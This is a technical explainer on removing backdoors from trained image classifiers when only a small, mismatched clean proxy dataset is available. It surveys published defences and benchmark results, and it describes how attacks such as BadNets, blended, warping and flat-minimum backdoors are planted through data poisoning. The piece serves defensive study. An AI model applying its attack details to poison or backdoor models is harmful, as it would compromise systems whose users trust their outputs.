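# Removing a backdoor from a trained model with a small clean proxy dataset

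## The backdoored model, the missing training data and the proxy

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a machine-learning model. The model works normally unless an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, which makes it return an output the attacker chose. Purification changes the trained model's weights (the numbers learned in training) so that the trigger stops working but the model otherwise behaves normally. Most purification methods need some clean data similar to the model's training data, which the defender often doesn't have.

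Suppose a company downloads a traffic-sign classifier from a public model hub. The maker trained it on proprietary dashcam images and will not release them. The classifier does well on every photograph the company tries, but the company has reason to distrust the uploader and suspects a backdoor. It has only a folder of public photographs of street signs, taken with other cameras and partly in other countries. A folder like this is called a proxy dataset when it is used for purification in place of the original training data. Papers also call it auxiliary data or a base set.

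Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built nearly the same classifier in *BadNets*. They took 8,612 images of US traffic signs, added a small yellow square to some of the stop signs, relabelled those as speed-limit signs and trained a sign detector on the mixture. The detector averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean images, against 90.0% for one trained only on clean images, a gap too small for a buyer to notice. It classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

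### Two numbers

The victim model is the model under repair, and the target class is the class the attacker wants it to output when the trigger is present. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) defines a backdoor as a hidden pattern that produces unexpected behaviour if and only if the trigger is in the input. Because the backdoor has no effect without the trigger, ordinary testing misses it, and every experiment in this field reports two numbers. Clean accuracy (ACC) is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs for which the model gives the attacker's output.

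Suppose a test set holds 1,000 clean photographs, 100 of them showing speed-limit signs, the target class. The victim classifies 930 correctly, so its ACC is 93%. A tester who knows the trigger then pastes it onto the 900 photographs of other signs, and the victim classifies 855 of them as speed-limit signs, so its ASR is 855/900, or 95%. After a repair, the model classifies 910 clean photographs correctly and 18 of the 900 triggered ones as speed-limit signs. Its ACC is now 91% and its ASR is 2%, which would count as a success in most papers.

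The second count excludes the 100 speed-limit photographs because a model that reads them as speed limits is correct. If they were included, a flawless model would have an ASR of 10%. The remaining 2% may not come from the backdoor, since clean models also occasionally misread signs. The company in the example can compute only ACC, because computing ASR requires the trigger. The ASR figures in the literature therefore come from researchers who planted the backdoor themselves.

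### What the defender has

Work on this problem usually assumes that the defender has the victim model's weights and can change them. The defender does not know the trigger or the target class, has no training data it can trust, and has too little proxy data to train a replacement. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this setup. So does *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2021), where the defender has a small in-distribution set, meaning data from the same source as the victim's clean training data.

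A defender without access to the weights cannot purify the model. *ODPure* (2026), a defence for object detectors, covers a defender who can only send images to a model and see its outputs, so it has to neutralise the trigger in each input at the moment of use. With plenty of clean labelled data, the company would discard the backdoored model and train a new one. "Too little" data for that usually means a few per cent of the original training set. Wei and colleagues set the proxy at 5% of it, and *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) uses 1% to repair malware classifiers.

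The proxy also has to be clean, and the methods assume that it is without checking. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Turning a Curse into a Blessing* that if images of the target class in the proxy contained the trigger, training on them would strengthen the association the repair is meant to erase.

The defender of a large model often also has the weights from before fine-tuning. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions about images. Builders commonly make these models by fine-tuning a small module that connects a public image encoder to a public language model. The defender in this study has the suspect module, a few clean samples and the public weights from which the fine-tuning began. The defender can use those earlier weights for comparison, which the owner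 of a traffic-sign classifier may not be able to do.

### Why the training data is missing

Training data is most often missing because companies keep it secret. Chen and colleagues note that companies often train on proprietary datasets, and that hubs such as TensorFlow Hub offer models for download without their training data. This is becoming more common. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed the download history of Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models. They found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

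The same gap appears in individual language model releases. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 41 releases or groups of releases. Of the 27 that offer weights without substantial access to the rest, none met the criterion for data that outsiders could replicate. This is partly by definition, because access to data helped determine which releases went into that group. The audit also covers only pretraining, and a backdoor can also enter during later fine-tuning.

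Nguyen and colleagues mention that, under retention and privacy policies, even the organisation that trained a model may no longer be able to open its training set. In other cases the data is available but cannot be trusted. Their malware classifiers, for example, learn from public repositories to which anyone can contribute, including attackers. A defender could try to filter out the poisoned samples, but would need a reliable way to identify them. To get a clean subset of poisoned training data for their experiments, Wei and colleagues assumed perfect knowledge of which samples were poisoned, which a real defender does not have.

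### How a proxy can differ from the original

A proxy can differ from the victim model's training data in several ways, which vary more or less independently. Wei and colleagues found that how well a given repair method works depends on the type of proxy.

One way the proxy can differ from the training data is in how its inputs look, which is called domain mismatch. Wei and colleagues created a mild mismatch by training the victim model without brightness changes and then brightening a benchmark's images. The objects and labels stayed the same.

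A task mismatch means that the proxy's labels or required outputs differ from those of the original training data. The US traffic sign detector of Gu and colleagues has three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The Swedish sign dataset they used elsewhere in the paper has five, including "mandatory" and "information", which the US model cannot output. They were adapting the model to Sweden, so they could replace its final layers. A company that wants to keep its US classifier cannot do that, and has to drop those images, relabel them or use a method that ignores labels. The mismatch is less clear-cut for language models, because the "label" is a whole written answer. One test in *Simulate and Eliminate* (2024) uses OpenOrca to repair a model fine-tuned on Stanford Alpaca. Both datasets broadly consist of instructions with answers.

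The size of the proxy dataset also matters. Zeng and colleagues report that their method, I-BAU, still works with 100 clean images. Chen and colleagues, a later team with several of the same members, say its performance degrades quickly when the clean in-distribution set shrinks. Both can be true, but it is better to plan for the quick degradation.

A proxy dataset can be large without being varied. In *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022) assembled a proxy of 20,000 images, twenty from each of 1,000 classes. A set of 20,000 frames from one parked car would be just as large but would exercise far less of the network.

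Finally, the proxy may have no labels. Photographs collected from the web often have none, and Pang and colleagues designed their method for that case. Without labels, a defender can't use any repair that requires the correct label for each proxy image.

### Four ways to repair a model

Fine-tuning continues the backdoored model's ordinary training on the proxy and its labels. The model may forget the link between trigger and target class because nothing in the proxy reinforces it. In a comparison by Pang and colleagues, where the defender had labelled in-distribution images, fine-tuning cut the ASR of a BadNets backdoor from 99.93% to 9.70%, but it cut the ASR of the label-consistent backdoor described below only from 99.55% to 97.14%.

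Pruning switches off the neurons that seem to carry the backdoor. Gu and colleagues found evidence of such neurons in their detector's last convolutional layer, where some groups were active only when the trigger was in the picture. Fine-Pruning, an early method, removes neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs and then fine-tunes what is left. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) instead looks for neurons that harm the model's answers most when disturbed, and learns a mask that removes them. Both methods use the clean data to choose which neurons to remove, so if the proxy fails to activate a useful neuron, that neuron may be removed too.

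Adversarial unlearning first searches for a pattern that acts like a trigger and then trains the model to resist it. Zeng and colleagues write the two steps as one objective:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

$f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and the $x_i$ are the $n$ clean images with their correct labels $y_i$. The loss $L$ grows as the model's answer gets worse. The perturbation $\delta$ is a pattern added to the pixels, and $C$ limits its size. The inner maximisation finds the pattern that raises the loss most across the clean set, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights until even that pattern has little effect.

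The formula adds the same $\delta$ to every image because a trigger has to work on any input, whereas ordinary adversarial training gives each image its own perturbation. An attacker would lower the loss on the target label, but the defender doesn't know the target, so the search raises the loss on the correct label instead. The formula also helps protect clean accuracy: since $\delta = 0$ is allowed, the worst-case loss can never be lower than the clean loss, so pushing it down holds the clean loss down too. But this protection covers only the images in the sum, and when those come from a proxy, the formula has no term for the victim's own kind of input.

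When Zeng and colleagues simply alternated between the two steps, ASR varied widely across 20 runs. I-BAU (Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning) corrects each weight update to account for how the worst pattern would shift as the weights change.

Distillation trains a second model, the student, to reproduce the victim's outputs on clean images. The student learns from soft labels, the victim's full set of class probabilities, so the method of Pang and colleagues needs no true labels. Because clean images do not trigger the backdoor, the student has little of it to copy. But their student starts from the victim's weights with a portion reset at random, and the remaining weights can still hold traces of the backdoor. An older variant, Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), uses a fine-tuned copy of the victim as the teacher, so it needs labels.

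### The benchmarks and the test attacks

Most image experiments use three datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training images of everyday objects in ten classes, so a 5% proxy is 2,500 images. GTSRB has about 39,000 training images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of the ImageNet photograph collection, with 200 classes. Some studies train the victim on it, and others use it as the proxy.

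Six attacks recur:

- BadNets puts a small fixed patch on some training images and changes their labels to the target class.
- Blended, from *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), mixes a pattern into the whole image; 115 poisoned samples were enough for an ASR above 97%.
- WaNet, from Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bends the image slightly and smoothly, and fooled human inspectors 28% of the time, against 7.4% for patches.
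- SIG, from Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, adds a faint wave of stripes to images of the target class only and leaves their labels alone.
- The label-consistent attack of Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, also keeps labels plausible, but makes the poisoned images hard to classify, so that the model leans on the trigger.
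- The input-aware attack of Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, uses a generator to make a different trigger for each input, and a trigger made for one image should not work on another.

The min-max objective fits some of these attacks better than others. A patch or a wave of stripes behaves much like a single pattern $\delta$ laid over every image, but a warp moves existing pixels, and input-aware triggers have no common pattern to find. The defence can still work when the fit is poor. In the comparison by Pang and colleagues, I-BAU with labelled in-distribution images reduced the ASR of the input-aware attack from 91.35% to 7.57%, but left the label-consistent attack, whose trigger is a fixed pattern, at 21.41%.

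## What theory says a proxy must provide

Clean data can leave a backdoor in place because no clean input contains the trigger. The training loss measures only performance on the proxy, so a backdoored model and a clean model that give the same outputs on every proxy image have the same loss. Ordinary training therefore does not select for the clean one.

### A model with three weights

A toy model makes the problem easier to see. It is an illustration, not a published result. The victim scores how strongly an image belongs to the target class by adding up three features:

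$$f(x) = 2\,x_{\text{shape}} + 1\,x_{\text{texture}} + 10\,x_{\text{trigger}}$$

The real task depends on shape and texture, and the third weight is the backdoor. The trigger feature is 0 in clean images. Pasting the trigger onto an image sets this feature to 1 and raises the score by 10, which outweighs everything else.

If the defender fine-tunes the victim on clean images with the victim's own scores as targets, the loss is already zero, so the weights stay at (2, 1, 10). Human labels might change the first two weights, but they could not change the third. Each weight's gradient is the error multiplied by its feature's value, and the trigger feature is always 0 on clean images.

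Now suppose the defender sets all three weights of a student to zero and distils the victim into it. The result depends on the proxy:

| What the proxy images contain | Student's final weights (shape, texture, trigger) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Only shape varies | (2, 0, 0) | Backdoor gone, texture lost |
| Shape and texture both vary | (2, 1, 0) | Backdoor gone, task intact |
| Both vary, and every textured image also carries 0.2 of the trigger feature | (2, 2.88, 0.58) | Part of the backdoor returns |

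The last case could arise if the trigger were a fine grid and the textured photographs contained something similar. For texture of 1, the victim's score rises by 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3. Many pairs of student weights would match that rise, and gradient descent from zero reaches the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which is 2.88 for texture and 0.58 for the trigger. Clean accuracy also falls, because the student gives texture almost three times its proper weight. If the amount of contamination varied from image to image, training could separate the two features and, if run long enough, would recover (2, 1, 10), which includes the whole backdoor.

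### The span argument

The same reasoning works for any linear model. Let $w^*$ be the victim's weights, $w_0$ the student's starting weights and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ the proxy inputs. With a squared-error loss, the gradient is

$$\nabla L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big((w-w^*)\cdot x_i\big)\,x_i$$

Each term is a number multiplied by a proxy input. Every training step therefore moves the weights along some combination of the proxy inputs, and the set of all such combinations is called their span. With small enough steps, training converges to

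$$w_\infty = P\,w^* + (I-P)\,w_0$$

where $P$ projects onto the span and $I$ is the identity matrix. Gradient descent recovers the victim only in the directions that the proxy inputs span. In all other directions the student keeps the weights it started with. Fine-tuning starts from $w_0 = w^*$, so it ends where it began, while a student reset to zero ends at $Pw^*$.

On a new input $x$, the gap between victim and student is $(w^*-w_0)\cdot(I-P)x$, so only the part of $x$ outside the span contributes. In the linear case, then, a proxy can look different from the original training data. Street signs photographed in another country would work as well as the original dashcam images if they varied in every feature the classifier uses.

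Coverage is therefore the first requirement. More images help only if they add directions. The proxy also has to avoid anything that resembles the trigger, and this can conflict with coverage. If an attacker builds the trigger from ordinary textures, no proxy can cover the textures and avoid the trigger. (Methods that generate proxy images from the victim add a stability condition of their own.)

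The targets must also be correct for the victim's task. If they follow some other rule $v$, the student learns that rule instead and converges to $Pv$. Using the victim's own outputs as targets avoids this problem, but the student then copies any part of the backdoor that lies in the span.

Finally, the defender needs a step that disturbs the backdoor, because clean training changes nothing outside the span. Pruning can do this, as can resetting some of the weights before distillation. Adversarial unlearning does it by adding a pattern $\delta$ to the inputs, which adds a new direction to the span. In the toy model, the most damaging pattern of a given size lies along (2, 1, 10), which is almost entirely in the trigger's direction.

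### A guarantee for one hidden layer

*Purification Of Contaminated Convolutional Neural Networks Via Robust Recovery* (Lu, Huang and Wang, 2024) uses the span argument to prove that a defender can sometimes restore a small network exactly. The network splits each of its $n$ training inputs into $m$ non-overlapping patches of $k$ pixels, compares each patch with $p$ learned filters, and adds up the results. During training, every update to a filter is a combination of training patches, so a filter's total change from its starting value lies in the span of those patches.

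Something then corrupts the weights. Each one has a probability $\epsilon$ of receiving an error of any size. If $\Theta_j$ is the corrupted version of filter $j$, $W_j(0)$ its value before training and $A$ the matrix whose columns are the training patches, the repair solves

$$\hat u_j = \arg\min_u \big\lVert \Theta_j - W_j(0) - A u \big\rVert_1, \qquad \hat W_j = W_j(0) + A\hat u_j$$

This step looks for the combination of patches that best fits the change in the filter. It measures the misfit by the sum of absolute differences, so a few very wrong entries cannot dominate the result. A similar step repairs the output layer, and neither step uses labels.

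The theorem assumes inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, bounded labels and small training steps. The network must be very large relative to its data, with $mn\log(mn)/k$ and $(mn)^3\log(p)^4/p$ both small. Few weights can be corrupt, because $\epsilon\sqrt{mn}$ must also be small. Under these conditions, the repair recovers every filter exactly with high probability. It recovers the output layer only approximately, because the span that contains that layer's updates shifts as the filters change. If the trainer freezes the trained filters before training the output layer, the repair recovers both exactly.

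This guarantee does not cover a defender with a proxy, because the repair needs the actual training inputs and the weights from before training. The owner of a model fine-tuned from public weights may have those earlier weights, but in this problem nobody has the training inputs. The proof does not cover even fresh data from the same distribution. The theorem needs far fewer patches than pixels per patch, and in that case a new set of Gaussian inputs would span almost entirely different directions from those of the training inputs.

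The proof also models the corruption as random noise independent of the data. A real backdoor comes from training on poisoned images, so its effect on the weights is not random.

Lu and colleagues tested the method on real backdoors in networks trained on 99 handwritten digits (zeros, ones and twos) from MNIST. A trigger in the first five pixels made the networks classify an image as zero. With 30% of the training images poisoned, ASR reached 100%. After repair it stayed near 33%, roughly the level of random guessing among three classes, even when the repair used only nine images. Repairing with about 10% of the training images lowered accuracy by around 5 points. Images of the same three digits from outside the training set gave similar results.

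The effect was weaker on greyscale CIFAR-10 images of three classes, where repair with a third of the training images cut ASR by only about 20%. Repair also improved networks with up to three hidden layers, but they lost some accuracy when the repair images came from outside the training set.

These tests suggest that real images of the same kind share enough structure for the method to work in cases its proof doesn't cover. However, the outside images came from the same classes and distribution, and the researchers limit their conclusion to that case. When they added random noise to the weights, using fewer images improved recovery, because a smaller span is easier to separate from the noise. But a smaller span also covers less of the task, and in the backdoor tests using fewer images lowered accuracy.

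### Where deep networks differ

The three features in the toy model are fixed, but a deep network computes its features in inner layers that fine-tuning also changes. A single weight usually helps to process many patterns, so an update computed on clean images can weaken the response to the trigger by accident. This is probably why fine-tuning removes some backdoors, even though it could not do so in a purely linear model.

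The span also changes during training. Each step still follows a combination of the proxy examples' gradients, but those gradients depend on the current weights. Clean images also usually contain at least a trace of some feature that resembles the trigger. The linear argument is therefore a guide to what can go wrong, but finding out whether a given backdoor survives requires experiments.

Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, looked at what fine-tuning does to backdoors in a standard image network. They took models with four different backdoors and fine-tuned each on all the clean data available, so that a shortage of data could not explain a failure. They then followed the straight line from the original weights through the fine-tuned ones and as far again beyond:

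$$\theta_t = \theta_{\text{init}} + t\,(\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_{\text{init}}), \qquad 0 \le t \le 2$$

At each point they measured the clean loss and the backdoor loss, which is low when the model gives the attacker's output on triggered images. Between $t=0$ and $t=1$ the clean loss fell, but the backdoor loss stayed low for every attack except BadNets. Fine-tuning had settled in a region where the model did well on clean images and the backdoor still worked. A little beyond $t=1$ the backdoor loss rose sharply, while the clean loss hardly changed.

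Their explanation starts from the assumption that the original weights are a local minimum of the backdoor loss $L_{bd}$. Near a minimum, with $\Delta = \theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_{\text{init}}$,

$$L_{bd}(\theta_t)-L_{bd}(\theta_{\text{init}}) \approx \frac{t^2}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H\,\Delta$$

where $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the loss curves. The right-hand side cannot be negative, so the backdoor should weaken with the square of the distance. It can be zero, though. If fine-tuning only moves weights that the trigger does not use, going further in the same direction won't help.

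### Moving away from the backdoor

Distance-Driven Detoxification (D3) turns this observation into a repair. It looks for the weights furthest from the victim's that still do well on clean data:

$$\max_\theta\ d(\theta,\theta_{\text{init}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_{cl}}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]\le\epsilon$$

Here $d$ is a distance between two sets of weights, $D_{cl}$ is the clean dataset and $\epsilon$ is the highest average loss the defender will accept on it (unrelated to the $\epsilon$ of the previous theorem). In practice D3 measures distance only in the network's linear layers, because moving every weight would overfit a small dataset. It also holds the overall size of those weights fixed, since otherwise the method could gain distance just by scaling them up, which barely affects the predictions. A penalty replaces the hard limit on the loss:

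$$\min_\theta\ -d(\theta_s,\theta_{\text{init},s}) + \lambda\max\big(0,\ L_{cl}(\theta)-\epsilon\big)$$

The subscript $s$ marks the selected layers, $L_{cl}$ is the average clean loss, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the method penalises clean loss above the limit. With 5% of CIFAR-10 as the clean set, plain fine-tuning cut the ASR of the Blended attack only from 99.92% to 96.11%. D3 cut it to 0.22%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.47% to 92.29%. Raising $\lambda$ from 10 to 40 improved accuracy on this attack by half a point but raised the ASR to 23.36%.

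An attacker who expects fine-tuning can train the backdoor into a flat region, where the curvature $H$ is small and a small change to the weights barely weakens the backdoor. Wei, Liu and Zha built such attacks. Against the strongest version of BadNets, fine-tuning left an ASR of 71.24%, compared with 1.24% for D3.

The constraint limits the loss only on $D_{cl}$, which is the weak point for a defender with a proxy. In the toy model, suppose the proxy varies only in shape and the constraint holds the shape weight at 2. The point furthest from the victim with the same overall size is then (2, −1, −10). The trigger no longer pushes images towards the target class, but the texture weight has also changed sign, which is worse than losing texture altogether. If the proxy also varies in texture, the furthest point is (2, 1, −10), which leaves clean images unharmed. A method that pushes weights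 away from their old values needs good proxy coverage even more than distillation does.

Wei, Liu and Zha tested D3 with one kind of substitute data, 2,500 synthetic images made to resemble CIFAR-10. It worked almost as well as with real images, reaching 90.42% accuracy and 1.11% ASR against BadNets, compared with 90.77% and 0.74%. The result is encouraging, but the test was mild because the synthetic images had the same classes as the originals and closely imitated them.

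### Limiting what the model forgets

The opposite approach is to hold the model close to its old weights and let only the backdoor change. Neural Mask Fine-Tuning (NFT), which Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification*, leaves the weights as they are and trains one multiplier, or mask value, for each neuron:

$$\min_{M}\ L^{\text{mix}}(\theta\odot M) + \eta_c\,\lVert M_0-M\rVert_1, \qquad \mu(l)\le m_l^{(i)}\le 1$$

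The mask value $m_l^{(i)}$ scales all the weights feeding neuron $i$ in layer $l$, and $\theta\odot M$ is the scaled model. All the values start at 1, written $M_0$. Training can turn a neuron down but cannot change what it responds to. The floor $\mu(l)$ falls from layer to layer, so later layers can change more. The last term, with strength $\eta_c$, pulls every value back towards 1. Its strength per class rises as the number of images falls. With very few images, accuracy was about 7 points lower without this term.

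The loss $L^{\text{mix}}$ uses MixUp, a standard technique that trains the model on weighted blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions. Here it is meant to disrupt the backdoor without having to search for the trigger. For two-class problems, the paper proves that the MixUp loss is at least as large as an approximation of the loss on triggered images with their correct labels. Lowering the MixUp loss should therefore lower that approximation too.

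This holds only for small triggers, and the proof assumes that the model is no more sensitive to the trigger than to the image. In the toy model, for an image with shape and texture of 1, the bound covers triggers of size below 0.3, while the real trigger has size 1. A stronger backdoor lowers the limit further. MixUp can't extend the span either, since a blend of two images without the trigger doesn't contain it. Any success must come from deep networks sharing neurons between patterns.

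In the paper's tests, NFT with 1% of CIFAR-10's training set lowered ASR by an average of 95.56 points across 14 attacks and accuracy by 1.81 points. But Karim and colleagues report that plain fine-tuning left the Blended attack with an ASR of 4.81%, compared with 96.11% in the D3 paper. Both studies poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10. Neither explains the gap, and differences in the trigger or the fine-tuning settings could account for it. Within the D3 paper, plain fine-tuning with 5% of the data reduced the input-aware attack's ASR from 98.26% to 1.72%, although this was one of the attacks that seemed to survive in the straight-line experiment. Fine-tuning can get stuck near a backdoor, but how often this happens depends heavily on the setup.

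Fisher Information guided Purification (FIP), from the same group, protects each weight according to how much clean data depends on it. The method appears in Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*. It rests on the observation that backdoored models settle in sharper minima than clean ones, meaning that small changes to the weights raise the loss quickly. The objective is

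$$\min_\theta\ L(\theta) + \eta_F\,\mathrm{Tr}(F) + \frac{\eta_r}{2}\sum_i \bar F_{ii}\,(\theta_i-\bar\theta_i)^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean data. The second term targets the backdoor by pushing the model towards a flatter region. $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, and $\mathrm{Tr}(F)$, the sum of its diagonal, is an approximate measure of sharpness that takes little compute. The third term keeps the model close to the victim's weights $\bar\theta$. $\bar F_{ii}$ is the average squared change in the log-probability of the correct label per unit change in weight $i$, measured once on the clean data before the repair. Weights with a high $\bar F_{ii}$ can move only a little, and the others can move almost freely. The constants $\eta_F$ and $\eta_r$ set the strength of the second and third terms.

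A faster version splits each layer's weight matrix into fixed directions and adjustable strengths (its singular values) and trains only the strengths. For one typical layer, this reduces the number of trainable values from 819,200 to 256. Using ten images, one for each CIFAR-10 class, FIP reduced the ASR of BadNets to 7.38% and lowered accuracy from 92.96% to 83.82%. With the same ten images, the pruning method ANP left an ASR of 64.73% and an accuracy of 56.28%.

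### Can the anchor protect the wrong weights?

FIP assumes that the clean data has a distribution similar to the victim's. A mismatched proxy could make the importance scores wrong in two ways, both of which occur in the toy model. For a linear model with squared error, a weight's importance is proportional to the average squared value of its feature.

If the proxy varies only in shape, the texture weight gets an importance of zero. The anchor then doesn't constrain that weight, so whatever step disturbs the backdoor can also destroy what the model learned about texture.

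The other error is worse. Suppose again that every textured image carries 0.2 of the trigger feature. If the texture weight has an importance of 1, the trigger weight has an importance of only 0.2² = 0.04. The penalty is this importance multiplied by the square of the distance the weight moves. Removing the backdoor moves its weight from 10 to 0, for a penalty of 0.04 × 10² = 4. Deleting texture moves its weight from 1 to 0, for a penalty of 1 × 1² = 1. The anchor therefore penalizes removing the backdoor four times as heavily as deleting a feature the task needs.

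The anchor does not seem to protect backdoors when the proxy data come from the victim's own distribution. Karim and colleagues ran the fast version with and without the anchor on eight attacks. Removing it lowered accuracy by 2 to 3.2 points. ASR changed by less than 0.4 points in every case, falling for four attacks and rising for the other four. Clean data from that distribution apparently contain little that resembles these triggers.

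The composite attack is a harder case because its trigger combines ordinary features of the dataset, so clean images contain parts of it. It left the highest ASR of all 14 attacks on CIFAR-10 under both methods, 14.60% for FIP and 21.60% for NFT. This is consistent with the concern about overlap between trigger and task, but it does not show that the anchor is the cause, because the five rival methods in the FIP comparison left higher ASRs than FIP, from 17.72% to 26.72%.

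The mask penalty in NFT treats all neurons alike, so it avoids wrong rankings but restrains backdoor neurons as strongly as useful ones. The objection to FIP therefore remains a plausible risk for a mismatched proxy, which these experiments cannot settle because they used matching data. A defender who suspects that the proxy contains something like the trigger could weaken the anchor by lowering $\eta_r$. Removing the anchor entirely lowered accuracy by at most about 3 points with matching data, but the loss could be larger when the proxy covers less of the task.

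## Experiments that change the data and keep the repair method fixed

Most papers on purification test a new method on clean data that matches the victim model's. In 2025, Wei and colleagues instead took seven existing methods and varied the clean data. Their results are probably the most direct evidence on how a proxy's origin affects a repair. They also proposed a way to adjust a mismatched proxy before using it.

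The researchers trained each victim on 95% of a benchmark's training set, after poisoning a tenth of those images, and kept the other 5% back. Every proxy was the size of that 5%, so differences in size can't explain the results. They compared five kinds of clean data:

- Seen data: clean images from the victim's own training set.
- Held-out data: the 5% kept back, which has the same source but is new to the victim.
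- Brightness-shifted data: images with brightness changes that the victim never met in training.
- Synthetic data: pictures from image generators.
- External data, for CIFAR-10 only: ImageNet photographs of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, shrunk to CIFAR-10's size.

The external set has the same task as the victim and differs only in domain. For example, a truck image from ImageNet is labeled "truck", which is one of the victim's classes. None of the five sets has a task mismatch, so the results don't extend to a proxy whose classes don't match the victim's.

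The seven attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, SIG, the input-aware attack, the Low Frequency attack (LF) and the Sample-Specific Backdoor Attack (SSBA). LF adds a smooth pattern without sharp edges, and SSBA uses a neural network to embed a trigger in each image. All seven attacks targeted class 0, which is "airplane" in CIFAR-10.

Three of the repair methods were plain fine-tuning, NAD and the pruning method ANP. The other four were:

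- NPD, which inserts a small trainable layer that filters out features related to the trigger.
- FT-SAM, from *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023), which fine-tunes the model but takes each gradient at the worst nearby setting of the weights. This pushes the model out of sharp minima.
- FST, which fine-tunes while moving the final layer's weights away from their backdoored values.
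- SAU, a form of adversarial unlearning that uses perturbations which fool both the victim and the model under repair.

### Results for BadNets

The table gives ACC / ASR in per cent for a BadNets backdoor in PreAct-ResNet18, a standard image network, trained on CIFAR-10. Wei and colleagues don't list the backdoored model's accuracy before repair alongside these results, so the first row comes from the D3 paper by Wei, Liu and Zha, who used the same attack, poisoning rate and network but a different trained model.

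| Repair method | Held-out | Brightness-shifted | Synthetic | External |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (similar victim) | 91.32 / 95.03 | 91.32 / 95.03 | 91.32 / 95.03 | 91.32 / 95.03 |
| Fine-tuning | 88.72 / 1.90 | 88.23 / 1.57 | 86.19 / 3.23 | 76.42 / 1.67 |
| FT-SAM | 90.20 / 1.22 | 89.72 / 1.58 | 87.82 / 0.83 | 79.66 / 0.80 |
| FST | 86.53 / 0.23 | 86.31 / 0.53 | 85.04 / 0.29 | 77.55 / 0.29 |
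| SAU | 86.79 / 0.68 | 87.58 / 1.73 | 88.50 / 0.42 | 79.87 / 0.78 |
| ANP (pruning) | 89.03 / 1.28 | 86.91 / 0.28 | 88.44 / 0.46 | 82.74 / 0.00 |
| NPD | 87.85 / 0.20 | 87.58 / 0.38 | 87.30 / 1.00 | 84.33 / 0.11 |

Only one of the 24 repairs left an ASR above 2%, so for this backdoor the choice of proxy mainly affects accuracy. Fine-tuning on held-out images lowered accuracy by about 3 points, compared with about 15 for external images.

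Wei and colleagues conclude that repair preserves accuracy best when the proxy resembles the training data. Across all their experiments, seen data gave the highest accuracy. In the table, external data gives the lowest accuracy for every method, by at least 3 points. The other proxies rank less consistently. SAU did better with synthetic images than with held-out ones, and ANP did better with synthetic images than with brightened ones. A defender can rely on the gap between external data and the rest, but probably not on a ranking of the others.

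In the linear model of the previous section, a proxy from a new source does no harm if it varies in every feature the classifier uses. Here a new source did a lot of harm, even with correct labels, probably because fine-tuning also changes a deep network's features. It adapts them to 2,500 ImageNet photographs, and no term in the loss penalises losing features that suit CIFAR-10 pictures. Fine-tuning may have traded some of the lost accuracy for better performance on ImageNet photographs, but that doesn't help a company that wants to restore its old classifier.

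### When unfamiliar images help

Seen data can leave the backdoor in place. The clearest case Wei and colleagues found was plain fine-tuning against the Blended attack, where unseen data removed more of the backdoor. Fine-tuning also left the Blended backdoor almost intact in the D3 paper, which they list among the studies that used seen data.

Their explanation is that unfamiliar data pushes the weights further from their starting point. The victim model already fits its own training images, so the loss and gradients on them are small. Unfamiliar images produce larger errors and therefore larger steps. This agrees with the straight-line experiment in the D3 paper, where the backdoor weakened once the weights had moved far enough.

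The effect isn't reliable. For attacks that repair with seen data already removed well, using unseen data sometimes made the ASR vary more between runs, both up and down.

External data also seems to do little more to lower the ASR once the repair method moves the weights away from the backdoor. The comparison is rough because it draws on two studies with different victim models. With 5% of seen data, Wei, Liu and Zha found that FT-SAM reduced the Blended attack's ASR to 11.61% and kept accuracy at 92.67%. With external data, Wei and colleagues got an ASR of 10.07% and an accuracy of 80.45%. Across the five attacks for which both studies give figures, the ASR with external data was within 4 points of the ASR with seen data, and accuracy was 8 to 12 points lower.

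If a backdoor survives repair with data the model has already seen, the defender would therefore do better to change the repair method than the data. D3, for example, removed the same backdoor almost completely using seen data, with little loss of accuracy.

These tests use a strong version of the Blended attack. Wei, Liu and Zha explain in their supplement that the trigger image made up 20% of each blended picture, compared with 10% in the original FT-SAM experiments, and that this makes the backdoor harder to remove. The higher proportion may also partly explain why studies disagree so widely about whether plain fine-tuning removes the backdoor.

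### Methods that change fewer weights

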